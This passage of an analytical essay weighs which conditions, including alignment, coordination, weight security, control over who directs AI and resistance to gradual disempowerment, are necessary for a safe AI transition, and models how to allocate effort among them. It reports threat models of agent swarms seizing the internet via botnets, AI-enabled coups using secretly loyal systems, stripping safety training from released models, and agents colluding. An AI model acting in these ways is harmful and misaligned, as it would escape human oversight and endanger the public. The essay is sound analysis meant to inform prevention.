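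Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed. She wrote that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term, particularly research to support safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing AI companies than from regulation. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions. The commenter noted that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. On this view, the failure of a small field is weak evidence that the problem is too hard.

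A defender of the new strategy conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't assume that nobody would solve alignment in time. So MIRI's reason for adding political will to the list depends on its pessimism about alignment. If the encouraging results that Leike reports carry over to much more capable systems, this argument for a halt would be weaker, though arguments based on theft or abuse of power would be unaffected.

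MIRI has since worked out the policy in more detail. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four ways the world's governments might respond to advanced AI, and favours building an off switch that leads to a coordinated halt. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding out how to halt superintelligence development, from the broad plan to the details.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a draft agreement that would ban dangerous AI research and use several methods to verify that countries comply, while letting people keep today's safe applications. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They admit that the political will for it does not exist. If they are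 right, the agreement might no longer work by the time that will appears.

### Developers ask for coordination

In July 2026, people inside the AI companies added coordination to the list. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They write that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories want to be able to gain time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

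Amodei, Barak, Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Leike is one of the more optimistic people about alignment, so his signature shows that someone can believe humans can solve the problem and still want more time.

The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, but the agreement was limited. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories ask for the ability to slow down but do not call for a slowdown. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, an OpenAI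 co-founder now at Thinking Machines, would like developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to race, but it gives little support to any particular remedy.

Amodei went further in September. He had thought that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's reason for wanting a halt in 2023 was different, in that it expected alignment research to fail without more time.

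Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents similar to the one in the attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

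There are reasons to be wary of this testimony. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the claim that no company can slow down alone is convenient for a company that doesn't want to. But MIRI, which has no AI product to sell, had also concluded that only governments acting together could stop the race.

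Political leaders were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei's own position helps explain the suspicion, since he also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US. Alberto guessed that the slowdown wouldn't happen. But by November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China and reached an accord with AI companies that encouraged independent evaluation.

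In the same essay he proposed that US law should require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised. One reason is that the companies have commercial secrets to protect. Competition therefore makes coordination necessary and also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies are keeping to an agreement.

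### Why the lists grew

New evidence explains the changes of 2023 and 2026 better than it explains the earlier ones. MIRI cited new models and a shift in public opinion, and Amodei cited faster progress and a real attack. Bostrom had already described the danger of a race in 2014, and Critch and Krueger had listed it in 2020. The new evidence changed how urgent the condition seemed and who was willing to say so publicly.

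The arrival of new professions explains more of the list's earlier growth. Dafoe brought in the concerns of political science, and Hammond and colleagues drew on game theory and the regulation of financial markets. Soares writes that technical people know their own area is in a bad state but imagine that policy people have theirs under control, and that policy people make the same mistake about them. If so, listening to newcomers corrects this mistake. But specialists may also overrate the importance of their own subject, so a political scientist putting governance on the list is only weak evidence that governance is necessary. The arrival of new professions doesn't explain 2026 well, because many of the people who asked for coordination were engineers and alignment researchers.

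A third possibility is that earlier authors left conditions out because they expected one project to pull far ahead very quickly. This fits Bostrom and the work on many systems, because if one AI soon controls everything, it hardly matters how several AIs with different owners get along. It also fits the readers who wanted to lengthen Lintz's list because they expected gradual progress. But Soares imagined a single project saving the world and still wrote one of the longest lists, since such a project can fail through bad management, leaks or lack of time. The developers' statement of 2026 is also evidence against this explanation, because its signatories want coordination out of fear that progress will become too fast. Assuming a fast takeoff by one project removes some conditions, particularly those about relations between many AI systems, but makes others more pressing.

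Races between developers have appeared throughout, in the work of people who disagree about takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and whether to stop. That agreement is some evidence that races matter, but less than the number of authors suggests, because they did not all work independently. Soares and Lintz discussed the model with each other, Hammond and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger, and Amodei signed the statement whose title he adapted for his essay. Misuse has appeared less consistently. Soares set it aside because he trusted the people who would be in charge, and Lintz did not make it a pillar, so someone relying only on the 2022 lists would have no condition for misuse and might not know why Soares left it out. MIRI's conditions for ending a halt do include keeping AI from malicious actors.

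## Testing whether each condition is really necessary

One plausible story of failure is enough to add a condition to a list of necessary ones, so these lists tend to grow. Anyone deciding which condition to work on needs a stricter test that they can apply to one condition at a time.

1. Suppose that people meet every other condition and fail at this one. How likely is catastrophe?
2. Look for a substitute, meaning something else that would prevent the catastrophe.
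3. Decide whether people need the condition to survive and keep control, or only to have a good future.
4. Check that it isn't another item on the list under a second name.

Suppose someone driving across a desert lists water, fuel, a map, air conditioning and a full tank as necessary for the trip. Without water they die. They can do without the map if they have satellite navigation, air conditioning only makes the trip pleasant, and a full tank is fuel again. If the driver multiplies the probabilities of having each item to estimate the chance of getting across, counting fuel twice makes the estimate too low. If, say, the chance of having enough fuel is 0.8, fuel should multiply the total by 0.8, but listing it twice multiplies the total by 0.64.

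Casper's *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* lists five conditions for whoever controls AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The group must keep out people who would cause havoc, want a good future, stay stable over time, solve alignment, and be able to survive disasters. The last condition may not be necessary, because if the other four hold there may be no disaster to survive. Casper calls it "really nice to have" and leaves it out of his summary. Keeping out dangerous people is really two conditions, since an outsider could either steal a system or build one. A commenter doubted that the list was mainly about AI, because any sufficiently destructive technology raises the same political problem. Casper replied that some of the remedies are specific to AI.

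The fourth step causes the most argument, because people can call almost any failure an alignment failure by defining alignment broadly enough. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that if every harmful outcome counts as proof of misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system did what people wanted by the standards of that time. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by consequences would have to call the system misaligned.

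One way to settle such disputes is to ask who would have to act to prevent the failure. If a developer could prevent it by building its own system differently, it is an alignment failure in some broader sense. If it would continue until people with other systems changed what they were doing, preventing it is a separate condition.

### Many people with obedient AI

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, makes a bleak argument about coordination in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He supposes that developers learn to align powerful AI and use the method to build systems that follow orders. More and more companies and governments will then get such systems unless somebody stops them. Stopping them would probably mean sabotage or force, which is very risky for a project with only a small lead.

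Each system could improve itself and invent weapons, so one owner could hide, build up strength and attack before the others were ready, and the others know this. Herd compares the owners to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the others, played only once so that nobody can punish a betrayal later. Peaceful owners may hesitate, which gives the most vicious owner the advantage.

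The risk of a catastrophic attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner independently had a 1% chance per year of starting one (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attack in twenty years would be about 33% with two owners and about 87% with ten. Casper notes that five organisations released comparable image generators between April and November of a single year, which gives some reason to expect many owners.

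Herd's conclusion depends on a first strike being likely to succeed. Nine states have nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945, partly because the victim could retaliate. If owners of powerful AI could watch each other and survive a first attack, defence might substitute for agreement. But nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage with weapons that don't exist yet, and far more than nine actors might eventually own such a system. The other substitute is a single project that stops anyone else from building powerful AI, which would remove the rivals but leave one group in charge of everything.

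Better alignment would solve this only if every owner chose it. *Alignment is not enough* uses the term "strong alignment" for something close to Carlsmith's complete alignment, and a strongly aligned system would presumably refuse to start a war. But one owner's strongly aligned system does not protect anyone from another owner who prefers an obedient one. Getting all owners to choose strong alignment is a coordination problem.

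Racing is a different kind of coordination failure, and it does overlap with alignment. Chan distinguishes alignment methods that work on any model, however capable, from methods that are guaranteed to work only up to some level of capability, which Chan thinks are more plausible at present. If developers had the first kind and used it, a race could not produce a misaligned system. With the second kind, a company could push its model past the guaranteed level to gain customers, and the alignment problem would be unsolved again. So listing "no racing" and "alignment" as separate conditions counts some of the same risk twice, unless "alignment" means a method that works at the capability levels developers will reach.

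### Stolen weights

Now suppose that alignment works and the known developers all keep a treaty, but a thief copies the weights of one of their models. A model from last year would give the thief little that others lack. If the thief copied the best model in the world, though, they would control it without having agreed to the treaty, and Herd's argument would apply to them.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to prevent this in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, summarises the findings in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states with huge resources, and defines five levels of security. The fifth, SL5, is protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable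 state hackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

Security practice still needs to improve. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, someone who helped write the standard says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, but expects this to become rarer.

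People can survive the theft of a model as long as no dangerous thief gets one close to the best before others can defend themselves against it. If survival required preventing every theft, the prospects would be poor. Suppose even excellent protection leaves a 10% chance of a successful theft every two years (another invented figure). The chance of at least one theft over ten years is then about 41%. Time can partly substitute for security, because a stolen model becomes less of a threat as better ones replace it, but only while the owners of the better models are willing to use them for defence.

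A second substitute would be a refusal that the thief can't remove, but the evidence is discouraging. Großmann cites Dev and colleagues (2026), who found that removing safety training from published models is easier than increasing their knowledge of biology. Published models also limit what security can achieve. If a company releases its weights, nobody needs to steal them, and a thief who steals another model gains only its advantage over the best free one.

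Security is clearly distinct from alignment, since a system's goals don't stop a thief from copying its weights. It is also somewhat distinct from coordination, because theft can happen while every agreement is being kept. But theft mostly does harm in the two ways already described, by increasing the number of owners who could attack and the number of people who could direct powerful AI without oversight. If something else prevented both harms, theft would be a commercial problem.

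### Who gives the orders

Chan tests the control question by imagining a company, Onus, that announces it has an aligned AI able to do any valuable computer-based task about as well as a human or better. A certificate shows, as far as possible, that the system will do what Onus intends without strange side effects.

Now that Onus has the system, criminals and foreign governments will try to steal it, the US government may seize it in the name of national security, and a competitor may be only months behind. Chan thinks a more legitimate body should take control, perhaps a council of major states that would have to agree unanimously to each use. Setting up such a body takes years, so the work has to start before the system exists.

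Chan doubts that Onus could just wait and do nothing rash, and uses a story to explain why. The company's head asks the AI for treatments for the hundred deadliest diseases and gets them, but health systems are slow to adopt them. So the head uses the AI to win over officials, with a few minor threats. Because poverty also makes people ill, the head then uses the AI to influence elections in favour of redistribution. Then there is an international crisis, and the head is in a position to settle it. Each step looks kind at the time, but in the end one person has remade much of the world without anybody's consent.

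The story is invented, and how convincing it is depends on how readers think powerful people behave. But it is harder to dismiss than a story about a villain because it doesn't require malice. Malicious use is also possible, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats misaligned AI and aligned AI in the wrong hands as the two horns of a dilemma.

In *AI-enabled coups*, also from 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain that AI might make it easier to seize a state by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The paper's main concerns are AI workforces loyal to the head of an institution, systems with secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group getting sole access to capabilities that would help in a coup.

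A permanent dictatorship would leave people alive, so the third step matters here. It counts as a catastrophe if losing human control means that people in general can no longer shape their future, which is surely the meaning most people would choose. It doesn't count if the phrase means that no human controls anything, because the dictator does. It is harder to establish that a dictatorship would be permanent. Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, the army deserted or the economy failed. An AI police force wouldn't desert, and might follow whoever the ruler named as successor.

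Without shared power, a good outcome would depend on the luck of getting a well-meaning ruler. Defenders of the single-bottleneck model sometimes argue that if the winner of the race wants to help humanity, nobody should want power shared with less trustworthy owners, and if the winner doesn't, nobody will be able to force them to share. This may be right about the period after someone has won, but before then, laws, boards, employees and voters can still affect who wins and on what terms.

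The objection about narrow alignment is strongest here. A developer could train its models to refuse to help with coups, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to do. This is a technical measure, so alignment research can remove part of the problem. But the person planning the coup may head the company or state that trains the model, and could leave the refusal out or add a secret exception for themselves, so someone outside has to be able to check for this. Control over who directs AI is therefore a separate condition by the test of who would have to act.

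One reader of *AI-enabled coups* also pointed out that a human takeover could make an AI takeover easier if the systems turned out to be misaligned. Anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and couldn't easily use other humans to monitor it.

### Society as a whole

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a war, a theft, a coup or an AI disobeying its instructions. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because neither can function without them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, and even dictators need people to guard them.

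Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. Companies that keep humans in charge lose customers to those that don't. Workers lose their wages, and with them the power to strike or boycott. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil money, which tend to depend less on their people.

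The obvious remedy, having the government pay everyone an income, makes people dependent on the state just when the state no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden and think it also happens in other attempts to use one institution to correct another.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In the absolute case, they can't afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and power. Absolute disempowerment is plainly a catastrophe. The relative case can be judged by the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), under which surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. By this definition, a population that is rich, idle and mostly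 ignored has not yet suffered a catastrophe if it could still vote to change things.

Hammond and colleagues warned that aligned agents can still come into conflict. Großmann's third claim is broader. He argues that alignment "does not compose", so even perfectly aligned systems would not make society safe. If a group needs its own separate kind of alignment, he argues, then the individual systems' safety guarantee has not carried over to the group, and the same problem recurs when groups of AI systems interact with human institutions.

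He cites several experiments. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with organisations of agents, using models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations did better at business goals and worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents that tend to conform can push a whole population to the opposite of the position each would have taken alone. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them talk privately. Some began to pursue conflicting goals, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do so.

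Großmann admits that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met, which is a serious gap because the claim is about agents that are. The outcomes are also a long way from catastrophe. A simulated company's poor ethics score supports the view that alignment is not enough for good behaviour, but it is little evidence about whether humanity would lose control. Großmann replies that nobody can identify catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society can cross thresholds. That may be so, and it is a reason to watch for trouble, but it is not evidence that a society of aligned systems would end badly.

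*Gradual Disempowerment* has a better account of how a catastrophe could happen, and its critics mostly dispute the claim that humans could end up powerless even if AI systems are aligned. Some argue that if everyone had a trustworthy AI adviser, they would ask it where things were heading and take its advice. Defenders reply that the advice might be to reform the government completely, which no individual could do.

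Other critics imagine a competition between two teams of people and AI systems. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second tells its AI to do the same, but to leave the humans in charge. If alignment is solved, the second team's AI can seek power by the same means as the first's and hand the decisions about how to use it back to the humans at the end, so staying in charge puts the team at almost no disadvantage. The reply is that relying on even an aligned AI system would be reckless without strong evidence that it is aligned, and gathering that evidence takes a lot of time and resources. Teams that say "seems aligned" and go ahead will move faster than teams that check. This reply seems right as long as checking remains slow and resource-intensive, so progress in that part of alignment would considerably weaken the case for expecting disempowerment.

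Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one person calls current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient", and another answers that corrigibility would solve this exact problem. Corrigibility means, roughly, that an AI system lets people correct it and helps them do so, though the commenter warns that researchers use the word in different ways. If the broad sense covers keeping people able to correct their whole society, corrigibility would solve the problem, but mostly because the definition includes the solution. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system can do what its own users ask while the overall result drifts away from what people want.

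*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved, but guesses that they are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good thing, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be. No one who considers gradual disempowerment more likely has offered a better-founded number. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally assume uninterrupted AI progress, which a public backlash or an economic crisis could interrupt while people still had influence.

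Some early signs may appear before machines compete with people directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, suggests that humans will first compete with teams of humans and AI systems. If the people on those teams let the AI make the value judgments, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while a person is nominally in charge.

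The remedies also show that much of this condition belongs under other headings. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI systems may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and AI representatives that argue for people's interests. The representatives would need to be aligned. The limits and taxes would need broad agreement among countries, since a country that adopted them alone would fall behind. So a good part of "society as a whole" is coordination again, among far more people than the handful who run the leading developers. The remaining problem is noticing a slow change while there is still time to reverse it.

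### Alignment itself

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else. His example is North Korea, whose leader is about as badly aligned with the rest of humanity as a person can be and has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs. Two hundred years ago he might have ruled the world with them, but today his country is poor and isolated because others are stronger.

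He then makes a rough model that measures intelligence in computing power and divides it among attackers, defenders, and people who just want to make money. Societies stay safe today because they spend more on police and defence than criminals and terrorists spend on attacks. AI would strengthen both sides, so the same balance could hold. He also thinks very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, so killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

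Barak concedes that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity. He also grants that AI may help attackers more than defenders, which would change the safe ratio. As an invented example, suppose defenders have 90% of the computing power, attackers have 5%, and the rest is neutral. The defenders have 18 times as much as the attackers, but if each unit spent on attack takes twenty units to counter, as could be true of an engineered disease, they would need 100% and would lose. Nobody knows the real figures.

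The main dispute is about how much technology favours the attacker. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis suggests that at some level of technology civilisation would be devastated by default. Barak rejects it, arguing that aligned systems, if they dominated, would discover dangerous technologies first and leave time to prepare. He adds that governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic how quickly they could impose harsh measures, but the pandemic killed millions of people despite those measures, which weakens the example. A reader of Barak's post objected that the number of people one evil person can kill has risen with technology throughout history, and that superintelligence would speed this up.

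Even if Barak is right that not every system needs to be aligned, some still do, because his defenders are themselves powerful AI systems that reliably do what people want. If developers all used the same flawed method, the defending systems could be misaligned too, leaving no defenders. Barak's argument also doesn't address Yudkowsky's claim that the first powerful enough system could kill everyone, because in Yudkowsky's scenario no comparable system exists to oppose it.

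There are ways to survive without aligned defenders, such as Carlsmith's options of not building superintelligent agents or keeping them under very tight restrictions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework for how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems. All of these require people not to give powerful AI wide freedom, which would take coordination. If many developers do give it that freedom, there is no good substitute for aligning most of the powerful systems.

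### The verdicts

Alignment takes up two rows because the test gives different answers for most systems and for every system.

| Condition | If it alone fails | Possible substitute | What is at stake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of most powerful systems | Catastrophe is likely if the systems have wide freedom to act | Not building them, or restricting them tightly | Survival | Necessary unless people hold back |
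| Alignment of every system | Serious harm, but probably not catastrophe | Stronger aligned systems used for defence | Survival only if attack is much easier than defence | Probably not necessary |
| Coordination | Risk of a first strike grows with the number of owners | Strong defence, or one dominant project | Survival | Necessary if many people own such systems and striking first pays |
| Security of weights | An owner appears who has agreed to nothing | A large lead over the stolen model | Survival, if the model is near the best | Necessary for the best models, but not perfect security |
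| Control over who directs AI | One group could rule permanently | Refusals that the group can't remove | Control by people in general, more than bare survival | Necessary if a permanent dictatorship counts as catastrophe |
| Society as a whole | People could slowly lose influence, perhaps for good | Trustworthy AI representatives, cheap checking and broad agreements | Control, and in the worst case survival | Unproven, and partly coordination under a second name |

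## How the conditions combine, and what one more unit of effort buys

To judge how much each necessary condition is worth, a funder needs both a list of the conditions and a rule for combining their separate chances into a chance of overall success. Even with the same three figures, different rules can lead the funder to different choices for the next grant.

### Alignment, and the rest given alignment

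Let A stand for "researchers solve technical alignment in time", and let "rest" stand for everything else that a safe transition needs. If no transition can be safe without alignment, then

P(success) = P(A) × P(rest given A)

where P(rest given A) is the chance that everything else goes right in the cases where researchers have solved alignment. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. Nobody has to assume that the conditions are independent, because any help that alignment gives to the others is already inside P(rest given A).

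People on both sides can accept this model. The single-bottleneck view is the special case in which P(rest given A), the chance of meeting the other conditions once alignment is solved, is close to 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's imagined sceptic in effect takes this view, expecting people with aligned superintelligence to solve their other problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(A) is 0.3 and P(rest given A) is 0.95. The chance of success is then 0.285. Perfecting alignment could add 0.665 to it, compared with only 0.015 from perfecting everything else.

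So the dispute is about the size of P(rest given A). An argument that alignment is very hard lowers P(A) but may not change P(rest given A).

Some people put P(rest given A) low. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* describes the most likely scenario as one where people succeed at technical alignment but fail at "societal alignment", meaning roughly that humans stay in charge and then fight or blunder. Of the three possible outcomes (alignment fails, alignment succeeds and the rest fails, or both succeed), the second can be the likeliest only if P(A) is above 0.5 and P(rest given A) is below 0.5. If they were 0.7 and 0.3, say, the three outcomes would have chances of 0.30, 0.49 and 0.21. Adding 0.1 to P(A) would then raise the chance of success by 0.03, and adding 0.1 to P(rest given A) would raise it by 0.07.

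If people could survive without alignment, for instance by agreeing not to build superintelligent agents, the formula needs another term, P(not A) × P(success given not A). If the probability of alignment is 0.3 and the chance of surviving without it is 0.1, this term adds 0.07 to the chance of success. The chance of surviving anyway also makes alignment work less valuable, because some of the worlds where that work achieves alignment would have survived without it.

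### A worked example

Split "the rest" into two steps, with invented figures again:

- Researchers solve alignment in time: 0.3.
- Given a solution, the developers of the most powerful systems apply it: 0.6.
- Given both, rivals coordinate well enough to avoid a catastrophe: 0.5.

The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.09. Out of 100 worlds like this one, 30 solve alignment, 18 of those also apply the solution, and 9 of those also coordinate.

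What would it be worth to add 0.1 to one of these chances and leave the others alone? Raising a chance p by an amount d multiplies the whole product by (p + d)/p, so the product grows by d × P/p, where P is the chance of success. The value of a condition, per unit of probability added to it, is therefore P divided by that condition's own probability:

| Condition | Probability | P divided by it | Gain from adding 0.1 |
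|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Solution applied | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Rivals coordinate | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.018 |

Alignment is the binding constraint because it has the lowest probability, but its lead over the other conditions is smaller than a count of the failures suggests. Of the 91 worlds that fail, 70 fail at alignment. Giving alignment a proportional share of the budget, more than three-quarters, would be a mistake because most of the additional worlds that solved alignment would still fail later. If ten more worlds solve alignment, six apply the solution and only three end well.

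Differences in cost can reverse this ranking. An extra percentage point of alignment is worth 0.30/0.18, or 1.67 times, as much as an extra point of coordination. If a point of coordination costs $10 million, alignment work is the better purchase as long as a point of alignment costs less than about $16.7 million. Alignment work is a better purchase than application work as long as a point of alignment costs less than twice as much as a point of application.

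This comparison assumes that a grant adds the same number of percentage points to whichever condition it funds, which might not hold. If a grant instead removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure, it adds 0.07 to the chance of solving alignment but only 0.05 to the chance of coordination. The chance of overall success then rises by 0.021 if the grant goes to alignment and by 0.009 if it goes to coordination, so alignment's advantage grows to a factor of 2.33. If a grant instead multiplies a condition's chance by 1.1, the chance of overall success rises by 0.009 whichever condition it funds, and alignment has no advantage.

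For long shots, it seems most realistic to assume that extra effort multiplies the chance of success instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points. If a research programme has a 1% chance of working, doubling the staff might raise that to 2%, but hardly to 11%. For pessimists, dividing P by a tiny probability makes each percentage point gained through alignment work look enormously valuable, but points may be almost impossible to gain when the probability is that low. MIRI's turn from research to politics makes sense for this reason.

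The result also depends on how the list is divided. If application and coordination are combined as "the rest", their joint chance is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, the same as alignment's. Adding 0.1 to either alignment or "the rest" then gains 0.03, so alignment is no longer ahead. But adding 0.1 to "the rest" is a bigger job than adding 0.1 to one of its parts, because it means raising application from 0.6 to 0.8, or coordination from 0.5 to 0.67. A condition can have the lowest number on a list simply because it covers the most, so a comparison needs to include the effort each gain takes as well as the probabilities.

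The example also changes only one chance and holds the others fixed. Work that raises all three a little can help more than work that raises only the lowest.

### The same figures under two other rules

The product rule applies when success needs every condition and each condition can fail even if the earlier ones hold. We now treat 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 as unconditional chances, meaning the chance that each condition holds without assuming anything about the others.

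The conditions may be nested, so that every world that meets a harder condition also meets the easier ones. This could happen if they had a common cause, such as how seriously people take the danger. People who took it seriously enough to solve alignment would also coordinate, and people who coordinated would certainly apply a solution if they had one. The chance of success is then the smallest of the three figures, 0.3. Every world that fails has failed at alignment, so adding 0.1 to the chance of solving alignment adds 0.1 to the chance of success, and better coordination adds nothing until the chance of solving alignment passes 0.5.

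If every world that solves alignment also meets the other conditions, the probability of meeting them given that alignment is solved, P(rest given A), is 1. This nested case is equivalent to the single-bottleneck model.

The other possibility is that the three figures are the chances of success for independent routes, any one of which is enough. ("Applying a solution" can't be a route by itself, so here the 0.6 is the chance that some third route to safety works.) All three routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.14, so the chance of success is 0.86. An improvement to one route matters only if the other two fail. The strongest route is therefore the best one to improve, because the other two are the pair most likely to both fail.

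| Rule | Chance of success | Add 0.1 to alignment | Add 0.1 to the 0.6 | Add 0.1 to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All needed, one after another | 0.09 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Nested | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one is enough | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

Extra effort does the most good when it goes to alignment under the first two rules, and the least under the third. Someone who argues that we should work on alignment because it is our weakest point is assuming that success requires it. If any one of three independent approaches were enough to make us safe, extra effort would do the least good on the weakest one.

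The any-one rule looks too hopeful for most of the conditions tested above. Obedient AI can still lead to war if many different actors control it, and a treaty doesn't help a developer that loses control of its own system. Agreeing not to build the systems at all comes closest to removing the need for alignment.

### Lintz's hundred points

The contributions of Lintz's three pillars (alignment, deployment decisions and coordination) instead add up. Humanity needs 100 points in total, which can come evenly from all three (33, 33 and 34) or almost entirely from one (90, 5 and 5). Lintz adds that each pillar generally needs a minimum, because even a cheap and easy alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it.

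Points measure progress, whereas the earlier figures were probabilities. Once every pillar has reached its minimum, a point on one is worth as much as a point on another, so a funder should buy the cheapest points. Suppose alignment stands at 40, deployment decisions at 30 and coordination at 20, each with a minimum of 10, and ten more points would cost $5 million, $6 million and $8 million respectively. The funder should buy alignment, although it is already the strongest pillar. If the scores were instead probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and the product rule applied, coordination would be the best buy despite its higher price. But if coordination stood at 5 points, below its minimum, more alignment points would not help until coordination reached 10.

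Two of Lintz's invented scenarios show how far he thinks strength in one pillar can make up for weakness in the others. In one, researchers stumble on a complete solution to alignment that adapts easily to new systems and send it to every developer in the world. Competition is fierce and leadership is poor, but developers recognise that the solution works and use it. In the other, the American and Chinese governments both take the danger seriously and appoint competent leaders, but they reach no real agreement and hardly anyone does useful research. Neither government releases its system, which could destroy the world, and the stalemate lasts fifty years, until people learn to run copies of human minds on computers and the copies solve alignment.

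In the stalemate, good decisions substitute for technical alignment less than they appear to. They provided fifty more years, and then somebody solved alignment. A minimum of 5 points out of 100 greatly understates how much alignment that scenario needed.

The effort needed to gain another point also changes as people make progress. Lintz gives the example of a foolproof way to read an AGI's mind, which might be worth 60 points on the technical pillar. Teaching developers to use it would then easily add about 60 more on deployment decisions, because anyone could see whether a system was aligned. The worked example left out this effect by holding the other chances fixed. Lintz also warns against multiplying three chances of 10% to get the overall odds, on the grounds that the pillars tend to succeed or fail together. He also wonders whether "50% success" on a pillar means anything. That doubt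 is fair, and it is a serious problem for the rule, because nobody can pick the points that take the least effort without knowing what a point is.

### O-rings, weak links and best shots

Economists have studied these rules for decades, mostly without AI in mind. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the launch temperature made one of them malfunction.

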